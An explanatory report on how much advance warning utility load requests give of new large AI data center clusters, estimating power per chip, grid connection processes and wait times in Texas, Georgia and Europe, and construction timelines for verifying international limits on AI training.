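# How much warning of a new AI cluster a grid connection request gives

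## What a grid request can reveal, and how to measure the warning

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies now use the largest ones to train and run AI models, and a single site can use as much electricity as a small city. A developer who wants that much power usually has to submit a *load request* to a utility or grid operator, stating how many megawatts (MW) the site will draw and where. The owner of a power plant files a different application to supply power. The utility's engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new demand, and the utility often has to build more of both. *Energization* is the moment the grid first delivers power to the site, often for a first phase that uses well below the full amount. The *time to power* is the time from the load request to energization.

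Once a building has power and cooling, its owner can install AI chips and have them running within months. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI models, and any such agreement needs a way to find large, undeclared collections of chips. If the request for power comes years before the chips do, someone reading utility files might learn of an undeclared site before construction begins. A *grid-records monitor* is anyone who reads the files for this purpose, whether an international inspectorate, a national government or a private research group.

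AI sites draw so much power in one place because of how developers train models. Training a leading model takes thousands of *accelerators*, chips designed for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that in conventional training, every machine works on the same version of the model and updates it after each batch of data. Developers therefore put the machines in one building, where updates travel fastest. The resulting cluster draws all its power from a single point on the grid. Parshall puts the load of a typical feeder, the line running from a local substation to customers, at roughly 6 MW, and the substation's capacity at 10 to 100 MW. A cluster drawing 130 MW would exceed the capacity of the entire substation, so its developer has little choice but to tell the utility in advance.

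### From chips to megawatts

An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. The chip itself draws 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.28 kW per chip. At that rating, 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts (MW), and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the same figure. 10,000 chips need 13 MW, though *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 10 MW.

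Servers seldom draw their full rated power. Parshall cites measurements in which the heaviest jobs averaged at most 76% of it, and assumes 80%. Cooling then adds another 30% to 110%. If cooling adds 60%, Parshall's central assumption, a cluster of 20,000 H100s averages 32 MW, as much as 26,000 American homes, and 100,000 H100s would average about 160 MW. That assumption suits small clusters with ordinary air conditioning. Big purpose-built sites generally cool more efficiently. If cooling adds only 30%, it roughly offsets the savings from servers running below their rated power, so 130 MW remains a fair working figure for 100,000 H100s.

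Newer accelerators need less. Parshall also gives ratings for two servers from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. The same arithmetic (80% of rated power, plus cooling) gives these approximate loads:

| Server | Rated power per H100-equivalent | 100,000 H100-equivalents, cooling adds 30% | 100,000 H100-equivalents, cooling adds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight chips | 1.28 kW | 133 MW | 163 MW |
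| B200, eight chips, air-cooled | 0.79 kW | 83 MW | 102 MW |
| GB200, four chips, liquid-cooled | 0.66 kW | 69 MW | 85 MW |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from Blackwell chips would thus need about 7 to 10 MW. That is near the low end of the threshold for a *large load*, a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold varies by region from about 10 to 75 MW. Where it is 75 MW, a developer could stay just under it with about 57,000 H100s, or with B200 servers equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

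The amount of computing a megawatt can support also grows while a request waits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 130 MW request sized for 100,000 H100s would power a cluster of about 400,000 H100-equivalents after a three-year wait. A monitor should convert megawatts into chips using the hardware likely to be on sale at energization, and treat the result as a range.

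Clusters too small to count as large loads can still matter to a treaty that limits AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). By the paper's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches that total in under three hours and one of 10,000 in 1.2 days. A cluster of 1,000, which draws about 1 MW, takes 12 days. Other proposals are looser, and Koopmanschap and Barten list limits as high as 10^27 FLOP. The largest of these clusters would take almost four months to reach that limit at the same speed.

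Even a training run of 10^27 FLOP may not show up in load requests, because developers can split it among separate groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall estimates that twelve sites, each with 2,048 H100s and drawing 3.3 MW, could finish such a run within two years, and no region would treat any of them as a large load. Grid requests can give notice of big, concentrated clusters, but a monitor needs other evidence to detect dispersed ones.

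### How verification proposals use power data

Researchers have recommended for some years that electricity be monitored, usually meaning the electricity a running site consumes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that five included power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe how a government could use energy data to check whether a facility exceeds the permitted size. The government obtains grid data through espionage, or places its own measuring devices, and estimates how much energy reaches the facility. It then converts the energy into an approximate amount of computation. This works only once the chips are running. Wasil and colleagues also say that verification should ideally supply "early and reliable warning signs", where early means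 before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A meter reading can give early warning if the forbidden training run lasts longer than the investigation, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a large cluster's run would be too short.

Scher and colleagues would look for transmission lines in satellite images and send inspectors wherever power use seems anomalous. They rate power monitoring as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no role at 1,000. One of their examples is an aluminum smelter secretly refitted as a data center. Inspectors could catch it by visiting, but someone monitoring load requests might see nothing, since a smelter already has its connection.

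Koopmanschap and Barten would search utility records for demand that stays high and flat through day and night. They acknowledge that a steady 10 MW load could be a data center, but it could also be a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. Parshall develops the method furthest, working out how to detect a hidden group of chips from feeder and meter data, and how many inspections it would take to find those that share a meter with a large factory. Parshall aims for discovery within two years, roughly the length of the longest training run worth starting under a strict treaty, so a site could operate for a long time before anyone finds it.

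*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower use of power measurements, with meters inside known AI data centers to check that the computation an operator reports adds up to what the chips could have done. For undeclared sites, it relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and staff interviews, supplemented by satellite images and open sources.

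The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled covert AI projects in 2026 for its Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide because they use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and customer records would lead to the rest. The estimate covers chips already made and delivered, so it again concerns finding existing sites.

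In these works, power monitoring locates or checks a cluster that is already drawing current. Their other proposals come closer to giving advance notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest using satellites to spot data centers and power infrastructure under construction, although they doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centers and would rather track chips from the factory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring purchases of equipment used to build and operate data centers. A load request is similar evidence because it records a plan, and it often comes before either the construction or the purchases. Its value as a warning depends on dates that the proposals do not call for collecting.

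### The dates and the formulas

Six dates describe any one project.

| Symbol | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| F | Filing | The developer submits the load request |
| V | Visibility | The monitor can first read some record of the request |
| C | Recognition | The monitor has enough evidence to treat the request as a credible large AI site |
| E | Energization | The grid first delivers power to the site |
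| B | Building ready | The building can house and cool the chips |
| W | Cluster working | The chips run together as an AI cluster |

The cluster needs both power and a building, so the later of the two controls the schedule. Installing and testing the chips takes some further time, I:

W = max(E, B) + I

*Usable warning* is the time from recognition to the working cluster:

usable warning = W − C

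The *response time*, T, is what a monitor or government needs in order to investigate and act once it has a credible warning. Subtracting it gives the margin:

margin = usable warning − T

If the margin is positive, officials can finish responding before the cluster starts. If not, the cluster will already be running while they work. Usable warning can also be negative, if the monitor recognizes the site only after training has begun.

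The terms I and E need care in practice. Crews often mount racks and lay cable before the power arrives, so I has to cover only the work that remains once both power and building are in place. Utilities often deliver power in phases, so E has to be the date of a phase large enough for the cluster. A site that has asked for 500 MW and received 50 MW can already run tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, so for a treaty that limits clusters of that size, E is the date of the first phase.

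### Why a long wait for power does not settle the matter

The monitor may not have years of notice, even though power takes years to obtain and chips take months. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a developer files a load request in month 0. The building will be ready in month 20, and the utility will deliver power in month 48. Installation and testing then take four months, so the cluster starts working in month 52. If the monitor recognizes the request in month 6, the usable warning is 46 months.

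Suppose the developer instead puts gas turbines on the site and runs the cluster from them as soon as the building is ready. The cluster then works in month 24, and the warning falls to 18 months. The utility's file still shows energization in month 48, but that date no longer affects when training starts. In the formula, the date on which the turbines can power the cluster replaces E. A long queue gives warning only to the extent that the developer has to wait in it, and a developer can also shorten the wait by finding spare capacity at an old factory or accepting a less reliable grid connection.

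Time to power can also understate the warning. Suppose the utility can supply the site in month 12, but the building isn't finished until month 30 and the cluster starts working in month 34. A monitor who recognized the request in month 6 then has 28 months of warning, more than twice the time to power. Because grid connection and construction happen at the same time, shortening one of them may not make the cluster start working any sooner.

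Recognizing a site's purpose late can shorten the warning as much as turbines can. If the monitor in the turbine case works out what the site is for only in month 22, two months remain. The purpose is easy to get wrong because a load request gives an amount of power and a location, and the applicant may be an unknown company. Load requests also share the problem Koopmanschap and Barten found with meter readings, since megawatts alone do not distinguish AI from other heavy users.

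Public sources help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images, acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes the group as cautioning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises against relying on permits and company publications alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

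That advice is sound, but following it shortens the warning. A satellite can confirm a data center only after builders have broken ground. A monitor who waits for that confirmation gets, at most, the remaining construction and installation time as warning, even if the utility received the request years earlier. Only someone who can judge a request from paperwork can use the early part of the wait for power. The warning also depends on access, because an outsider may not see the request until a regulator or newspaper publishes it, while a government with legal access to utility files could read it the day it is filed.

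### Response time

The response begins with questions to the developer or its government. An inspection may follow, and if the inspectors find a violation, negotiation and some form of pressure. Scher and colleagues give the most definite timetable. Under their draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If doubts remain, the agreement's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modeled the procedure, allows ten days for clarification.

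The fixed periods add up to about six days. The articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the Council's deliberation or for the inspection itself. The deliberation could take longer than the inspection, because the Council decides on challenge inspections by consensus and its initial members are the United States and China. An inspection in either country would therefore require that country's consent.

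Inspections are also scarce, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Pilz and Heim said this was probably an undercount. A monitor therefore can't send inspectors to settle every doubtful request, and has to assess most requests from documents.

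A cluster with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP about 28 hours after starting, before even the quickest response, the 36-hour acknowledgment, was due. If the limit is that low, nearly all of the response has to happen before the cluster starts running. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave some months to respond after the start for any cluster of up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Responding to a proven violation could take far longer. Scher and colleagues provide for sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, with sabotage or military force as a last resort, but they don't say how long these steps would take. Their historical examples suggest it could be years. The United Nations created a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq's failure to comply led to a bombing campaign in 1998. Koopmanschap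 and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future research, so their proposals offer little help in estimating the length of this stage.

No end-to-end figure for response time is available, so it makes sense to test the margin against several estimates. Two weeks is a reasonable guess if every party cooperates, and six months to a year if the case is contested. A serious dispute between major powers could last longer than any warning a load request is likely to give.

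The response time also depends on how early the warning comes. Two years before a cluster starts running, an inspector would find a construction site and no violation. Officials may then only need the developer to register the project and agree to monitoring from the day it opens, which is mostly paperwork. If they learn of the site a month before it starts, they may have to stop a finished cluster whose owner has already paid for the chips, which is likely to take longer and meet more resistance.

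## From load request to power delivery

Data centers ordinarily get power by requesting *firm service*, a connection that the grid must be able to supply at all times. *Speed to Power*, a slide presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), lists the usual steps as an inquiry, a formal request, engineering studies, an agreement, construction and the start of service (Frick, 2026). Some utilities publish a process with forms and deadlines, while others handle each customer case by case. In a longer report of the same name, Kahrl and Frick (2026) found only three regional grid operators with a process for large loads, covering Texas, New York and part of the central United States.

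Texas is the easiest place to follow a request. Its grid operator, ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), serves about 90% of the state's demand and has published its rules in detail.

### The steps in Texas

The inquiry is a conversation between the developer and the company that owns the local high-voltage lines, which ERCOT calls the transmission service provider. It has no set length, and any record of it stays with the two companies.

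ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the next steps for sites that need 75 MW or more. The developer files a request with the provider and pays a fee. The request states the site's peak demand and the date the developer wants power. Since December 2025, it must also include a preliminary *Load Commissioning Plan*, which schedules the steps by which the site will reach its peak. Once the provider has the information it needs, it notifies ERCOT, which gives the project a number. The engineers then hold a kickoff meeting to decide what to study.

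ERCOT's files are incomplete for earlier years. Before March 2022, each provider handled its requests alone. From then until December 2025, ERCOT's process applied only to loads due to connect within two years, so a monitor reading its files could not have counted on more than two years' notice. The newer rules removed the exemption for loads due to connect later.

In the study stage, the provider's engineers simulate the grid with the new load. They check whether any equipment would overload, whether the system would stay stable after a fault, and whether protective devices could handle a short circuit. Kahrl and Frick consider the studies the most time-consuming part of the process before construction. ERCOT's December 2025 rules set deadlines for ERCOT's own review but not for the provider's work. ERCOT had ten business days, which it could extend by 20, to comment on a draft report, and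 ten more to rule on the final version. In mid-2026 ERCOT switched from studying projects one at a time to studying them in batches, under its *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), but commitment and construction still follow the studies.

Under the December rules, once its studies had passed, a developer had 180 days to sign the agreements, put up financial security and tell the provider to start building. If the developer missed that deadline and the provider sent no update within another 30 days, ERCOT could treat the project as canceled. These deadlines and ERCOT's review periods add up to about nine months. If a project waits several years, most of that time must therefore go to the provider's studies and the construction, neither of which had a time limit.

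The provider generally starts construction only once it has the signed agreements, the security and the notice to proceed. When the work is finished, the developer asks ERCOT for approval to energize. ERCOT checks, among other things, that its computer model of the grid includes the new load and that the site's live data feed works. This approval gives little warning, because developers seldom wait long after receiving it to switch on.

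The site then increases its demand according to the Load Commissioning Plan. Each time the provider completes an upgrade in the plan, it needs ERCOT's written approval before the customer can draw more power.

| Step | Record | Who can read it at the time | What a monitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Correspondence, if any | Developer and provider | A possible site |
| Request | Application and preliminary Load Commissioning Plan | Provider, then ERCOT | Size, place, type of load, date wanted |
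| Studies | Study scope, draft and final reports | Provider, ERCOT, affected neighboring providers | How much power the grid can deliver, by when, and with what upgrades |
| Agreement | Contract, security, notice to proceed | Developer and provider, which confirms them to ERCOT | That the developer has committed money |
| Construction | New substations and lines | Provider, and anyone with recent satellite images | That work has begun |
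| Energization and ramp | ERCOT's approvals, updated plan, metered demand | Provider and ERCOT | When each block of power arrives |

### What outsiders can see

The public sees very little of this because ERCOT treats information about individual customers as confidential and publishes only totals. In June 2025 its board endorsed a rule, contained in ERCOT's *Board Report* (2025), for a monthly report that groups requests by zone, provider, type of load, size range and status. ERCOT should have at least five customers in a type of load before publishing a total for it, and can merge or leave blank any category that might identify a customer. An outsider can see that demand in a zone has jumped, but not who wants the power or at which site.

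The rule also calls for the quarter in which the provider submitted the project to ERCOT and the quarter for which the developer requested power. The first can be later than the developer's own filing date, and the second is only the developer's preference. The rule doesn't call for the quarter in which power actually arrived. Google (2025) proposed that ERCOT also publish the average length of studies for each provider, but the board's version left this out.

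Full access to ERCOT's files would not always help a monitor much. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that for many requests ERCOT knew only the megawatts, the timing and a basic location, and sometimes had no confirmed connection point. Rhodes and Weber's *The Texas Flex* (2026) adds that ERCOT's data do not separate AI data centers from other kinds. The monitor would often learn more from the provider, which receives the application first.

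Georgia Power, the main utility in Georgia, has no open queue where outsiders can look up requests, but it sends state regulators a quarterly list of projects. The public version is in some ways more revealing than ERCOT's totals. The *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) has a separate row for each of more than 100 projects. The company blacks out each project's name, city, county and coordinates, but leaves in its stage (technical review, signed request for service or signed contract), its size in megawatts, the quarter in which service should begin and the load expected in each following year. Most rows are labeled "Data Center/Crypto", so a reader can't tell an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine.

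The list covers the quarter that ended on March 31, and Georgia Power filed it on May 15. A project that entered the pipeline in early January would not have become public for about four and a half months, and one that entered in late March for about six weeks. Those delays are short compared with a wait of several years.

Readers can also infer some of the redacted details by comparing documents. At the end of March, Georgia Power had commitments from 31 large customers for 12,400 MW. On April 23, Georgia Power (2026) announced that it had 32 customers and about 15,600 MW, which suggests one new customer of about 3,200 MW. The company redacted the April increase in the cover letter to its quarterly report but printed it in a footnote. The March list includes one project close to that size, a 3,210 MW data center or cryptocurrency site that was then in technical review, with first service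 due in the second quarter of 2028. In August, Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) disclosed a contract for 3,210 MW but withheld the terms. The company had sent the contract to the regulator's staff on July 27, and approval followed 30 days later.

The matching sizes don't prove that these are all the same project, but that is the most likely explanation. If so, an outsider could have followed the state's largest contract from technical review to approval, nearly two years before first power, without learning where the site was or who would use it. Outsiders may soon learn a little more. In a settlement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power has agreed to publish a summary of each such contract and a report on its data center customers twice a year.

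Few utilities disclose even this much. Kahrl and Frick found that most transmission owners and distribution utilities publish no data on their load queues.

### How long the wait lasts

Published estimates of time to power mostly run from two to seven years. They measure different things, and few come with a method.

The property-services company JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection in primary data center markets at more than four years. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, repeats the figure as a US national average, a broader claim than JLL's. Lovely defines time to power as the time from a developer's first request until the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts, and writes that it was 12 to 18 months in 2022. A site that receives power in phases could start computing well before the full contracted amount is available.

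CBRE, another property company, gives a lower figure of two to four years for utility timelines, which it considers common in core markets, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* (2026). Area Development contrasts this with an older norm of 12 to 18 months, but that norm covers developing the whole data center, not the wait for power. Waits have probably grown since 2022, but these figures are too imprecise to show by how much.

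The highest US estimates apply to the most crowded places. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), write that developers in some regions wait up to seven years to bring a facility online. Lovely gives seven years as the average for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, report that upgrades and connection may take five to seven years or more. For contrast, they cite a veteran developer who told a reporter that a few years earlier the company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year.

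All of these figures are market estimates, waits that utilities quote to customers, or recollections. Measuring the interval would require the date of each request and the date the same site first received power, and no public dataset pairs the two for large loads. Kahrl and Frick note that even general information on load timelines is scarce. ERCOT evidently has some of the necessary data, since Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT considered adjusting its forecasts based on how many computing sites had energized as expected. With little effort, a government could order a utility to produce both dates for past projects and replace these estimates with a distribution of measured intervals.

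Henry's *Large Load Update* shows that developers of most of the large loads in ERCOT's process in late 2025 were aiming to start up by the second quarter of 2028, about two and a half years later. The latest requested dates ran to the end of 2031. A utility's studies can push these dates back.

Data from Georgia allow a rough check on whether utilities keep to their dates. Eleven of the committed projects on the March 2026 list had a first service date in that quarter or earlier, and Georgia Power counted ten customers online. The company appears to be keeping to its dates, though it may have revised them along the way. A monitor could check for revisions by saving each quarterly list and comparing the dates.

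In planning, a monitor should give more weight to the shortest waits than to the average. Data centers can go almost anywhere with electricity and a good internet connection, and Powell and colleagues describe developers who file requests in several areas to see which can serve them soonest. A developer hoping to avoid notice could do the same. Until better data exist, it is more prudent to assume a wait of two years than four for an ordinary firm connection in the United States. The seven-year waits in Virginia are little evidence that waits in Texas will also be long.

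### Congested hubs in Europe

Waits are longer in parts of Europe. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compiles lead times for major data center hubs, from planning to grid integration. Planning can begin before the load request, so these figures may overstate the wait between request and power.

| Hub | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 |
| Frankfurt | 7 |
| London | 7 |
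| Northern Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |

Song and colleagues also write that the grid side of a project typically takes five to ten years. Their own figure for Dallas is two and a half years, so the range fits congested hubs better than the world as a whole.

In some places a developer can't join the connection queue at all. Amsterdam has paused new data center projects, and Song and colleagues list Denmark and the Netherlands among the countries that have stopped accepting new connection applications. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have given priority to uses such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense.

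A ten-year wait for a grid connection mainly sends developers elsewhere, so it helps a monitor less than its length suggests. It also makes the request a poor guide to the eventual cluster's computing capacity. If chips keep improving at the 1.6-fold annual rate that Scher and Thiergart estimate, a megawatt would support about 27 times as much computing after seven years.

### Power plants wait in a different queue

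The median wait of four to five years that many discussions of data centers quote comes from *Queued Up*, Berkeley Lab's annual study of power plants and batteries seeking to connect to the grid. It does not measure how long a data center waits to receive power.

Requests to connect generation and requests to connect load are easy to confuse because utilities use the words "interconnection" and "queue" for both. Berkeley Lab describes its dataset as covering electric generating capacity, and the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition also discusses new generation. *Mind the Queue*, by the consulting firm BCG, says in a chart note that its US figures leave out demand-side requests because utilities generally manage those themselves. Lovely nonetheless cites Berkeley Lab's count of more than 2,060 gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW) of generation and storage while explaining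 why data centers wait. Rhodes and Weber's report, which is largely about data centers, includes a diagram of Berkeley Lab durations in which individual stages typically last 20 to 65 months. They correctly label it as a timeline for generators, but someone skimming for a number could miss that.

Engineers also study new power plants and new loads differently. Outside Texas, they usually check whether a plant's full output could reach customers when the grid is under stress, and the plant may have to wait for upgrades to distant parts of the grid. For a load, according to Powell and colleagues, they focus on reliability at the site and on how sharply its demand can change. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has standard procedures for generators, but as of June 2026 it had not adopted any for loads, so practice varies by utility.

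The generator queue still affects data centers indirectly. If new plants connect slowly, a utility may not have enough electricity to promise to a new customer. The Berkeley Lab medians are therefore useful for judging when a region's supply will grow, but a monitor who used them to estimate how long a particular site will wait for power could be wrong by years in either direction.

### What causes the wait

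Part of the delay is a backlog of studies. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT designed its rules to handle 40 to 50 large loads at a time, but it had received 225 new requests in 2025 by November 18. One request can also delay another. If site B signs its agreement while engineers are studying nearby site A, they have to treat B as part of the grid. The capacity they had counted on for A may then be gone, so they start the study again. Many of the requests are for a gigawatt or more, so adding a single site can change the result completely. Rhodes and Weber describe projects stuck in an endless cycle of restudies because the old process offered no way to reserve capacity.

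Waiting for equipment adds more time. Lovely says most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. The site also needs switchgear, the circuit breakers and switches that control power and isolate faults, and Lovely warns that contractors have to time their switchgear orders to match when power will be delivered.

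These delays add up because the steps happen in sequence. If the studies and agreement take a year, and the utility then orders a transformer that takes two to four years to arrive, the customer waits three to five years before it can be installed. That total is close to JLL's average. A utility could remove much of the wait by buying transformers before it has customers for them, which is one of the solutions Kahrl and Frick propose.

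New power lines are harder to speed up because the utility has to secure land and materials and assess the economic and environmental effects, and neighbors or local officials may object. A developer avoids most of this if the site needs only a substation beside a line with spare capacity. Two requests for the same number of megawatts can therefore have very different waits, and a monitor needs the study report, which lists the required upgrades, to tell which will take longer.

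Sometimes the wires are adequate but the region has too few power plants. Georgia Power, for example, has 15,600 MW of commitments, and in December 2025 state regulators approved about 9,900 MW of new gas turbines, batteries and solar power with storage to help it meet growing demand. In Texas, Rhodes and Weber calculate that serving every load in ERCOT's files would require all US power plant construction to move to the state and go about twice as fast. ERCOT doesn't expect all of those projects to be built, but it can't promise firm service to everyone who asks because the power plants needed to serve them all couldn't realistically be built.

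Technical rules can also change while a project waits. Data centers tend to disconnect and switch to backup power when the grid's voltage dips briefly. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) describes a July 2024 fault after which 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the eastern US grid. ERCOT has since proposed that large electronic loads prove they can ride through such dips, and has warned developers that they may have to modify their designs before they can receive power.

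Some causes of today's waits could disappear quickly. Better study methods could clear a backlog within a year or two, and manufacturers can build more transformer factories. The need for new lines and power plants will probably last longer. A warning system that assumes today's waits will continue could give much less notice than expected, even if no developer tries to evade it.

### First power comes before full power

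A site can usually start drawing power before the utility has finished every upgrade. The utility may be able to supply 100 MW from the existing grid, another 200 MW after it replaces a transformer, and the rest once a new line is complete. ERCOT's Load Commissioning Plan records this kind of schedule. If the studies show that the full load needs upgrades, the provider and the customer revise the plan to match the dates those upgrades will enter service.

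Projects on Georgia Power's list can take years to go from first power to full power. The largest project with a contract in the March 2026 report is a data center or cryptocurrency site of 1,429 MW. Its first service date was in the second quarter of 2024, but Georgia Power expected it to draw 768 MW in 2026 and 1,146 MW in 2027. That would leave it about 280 MW short of its full size more than three years after first power. A smaller project, of 192 MW, began service in early 2024 and was due to reach half of its announced load in 2027.

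Part of this gap may be the customer's choice, since a developer builds and fills one hall at a time, but the effect on the warning is the same either way. Another project on the list will start service in the second quarter of 2026 and eventually take 523 MW. Its expected load for 2026 is 53 MW, about a tenth of the total. Using the earlier estimates of power needs at an efficiently cooled site, 53 MW could run about 40,000 H100s, or Blackwell servers equivalent to about 77,000 H100s.

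Some first deliveries may be too small to matter. One 3,000 MW project in technical review is expected to receive only 5 MW in 2027, and several others are expected to start with just 1 or 2 MW. Amounts that small may be for construction and testing. But 5 MW could also support roughly 4,000 to 7,000 H100-equivalents, so under a strict treaty an inspector would have to check how the power is used.

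The total power in a load request is therefore a poor guide to timing. A monitor who expected the 523 MW site to begin training only once it had all its power would be more than a year late. The ramp schedule gives a better date, and utilities often collect one with the application. ERCOT has its commissioning plan, and Zahedi and colleagues found that Ameren, a Midwestern utility, asks for a ten-year demand forecast. If a treaty gave inspectors only one document from early in the process, the ramp schedule would be the one to request.

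## From breaking ground to a training run

A ramp schedule shows when power will arrive, but the cluster also needs a finished building. If the utility needs four years and the builders need two, the developer can leave the land untouched for the first two years. If power arrives before the building is finished, construction determines when the cluster can start. For a new site, build time is therefore roughly the minimum warning a monitor can expect, provided the monitor recognizes the site by the time work begins.

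Published build times often measure different things. Recent large US sites have mostly taken one to two years from ground-breaking to first operation, when the first computers run. Turning delivered chips into a working cluster takes weeks or months. Growing from first operation to one gigawatt, the size of the largest campuses today, can take about half a year to well over a year.

### The steps of a build

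Much of the work comes before construction starts, when a developer has to buy land, obtain permits and order equipment with long delivery times. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts, say in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that getting from land purchase to a finished data center can take more than four years. A company in a hurry can buy a site that someone else has prepared. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) cite an industry operator who said that specialist firms often obtain the permits and then sell the site to a large technology company.

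Once crews have cleared and leveled the land, they pour foundations and put up the frame and roof. Electricians and pipefitters install transformers, switchgear, backup generators and chillers. Technicians then roll in racks of servers, connect them to power and coolant, and join them with network cables. They test the whole system, replacing faulty chips and cables until the machines can run a single job together.

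| Step | Rough duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and leveling | 2 to 4 months | Equipment orders, the utility's own construction |
| Foundation, frame and roof | 5 to 9 months | Factory assembly of power and cooling units |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | 3 to 6 months | Rack installation in halls that are already finished |
| Rack delivery and installation | 1 to 3 months | Networking, fitting out later halls |
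| Networking | 1 to 2 months | Rack installation |
| Testing | 2 to 6 weeks | Installation in later halls |
| First training job | Days after testing | Construction of the rest of the campus |

These durations are estimates chosen to fit the dated cases below, because builders seldom publish dates for individual steps. The evidence is strongest for work visible in satellite images and weakest for networking and testing. Ordinary projects can be much slower, and Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets.

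A builder saves the most time by working on several halls at once and having factories assemble the power and cooling units while the shell goes up. But servers can't go in until the hall is dry and clean and has working cooling, and nobody can test the whole cluster until the network is in place.

Builders start a data center's roof well before the building is ready to operate. In *Google Omaha*, a dated record of a Google campus in Nebraska, Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 began operating at the end of June 2026, one year and eight months after the foundation. Builders had started the roof by March 2025, about four and a half months after the foundation, so about three-quarters of the build came after that. In October 2025 they were still installing backup generators, and only two cooling towers had fans.

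### Ground-breaking to first operation

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for dating these builds. It looks for three milestones:

- *Construction kickoff* is the start of visible land clearing or construction.
- *First operational* is the first sign that the site is drawing power for its computers, or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment.
- The *1 GW threshold* is the earliest date on which the whole facility's power capacity reaches a gigawatt.

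Satellite images don't show when servers are switched on, so Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The 150 days allow for interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, Epoch AI delays the estimated date until it finds evidence of both.

Many of the dates for first operation are therefore inferences. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI's record of a campus that Amazon built in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic, dates the start of land clearing to February 9, 2024. It lists the first seven buildings as operational on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. The two dates are about sixteen and a half months apart, but the last five months are an assumed installation time. If installation took only three months, the cluster was running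 two months before the recorded date. That kind of error is dangerous because a monitor would think there was still time to act.

After also looking at the surrounding equipment, Epoch AI estimated the time from roof to first operation at Omaha as six months for Building 1 and eight months for Building 2. The five-month default is a reasonable typical figure, but a monitor who needs the earliest plausible date should use a shorter one.

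The images and documents have other limits. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones arrive irregularly. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when a computing cluster is online.

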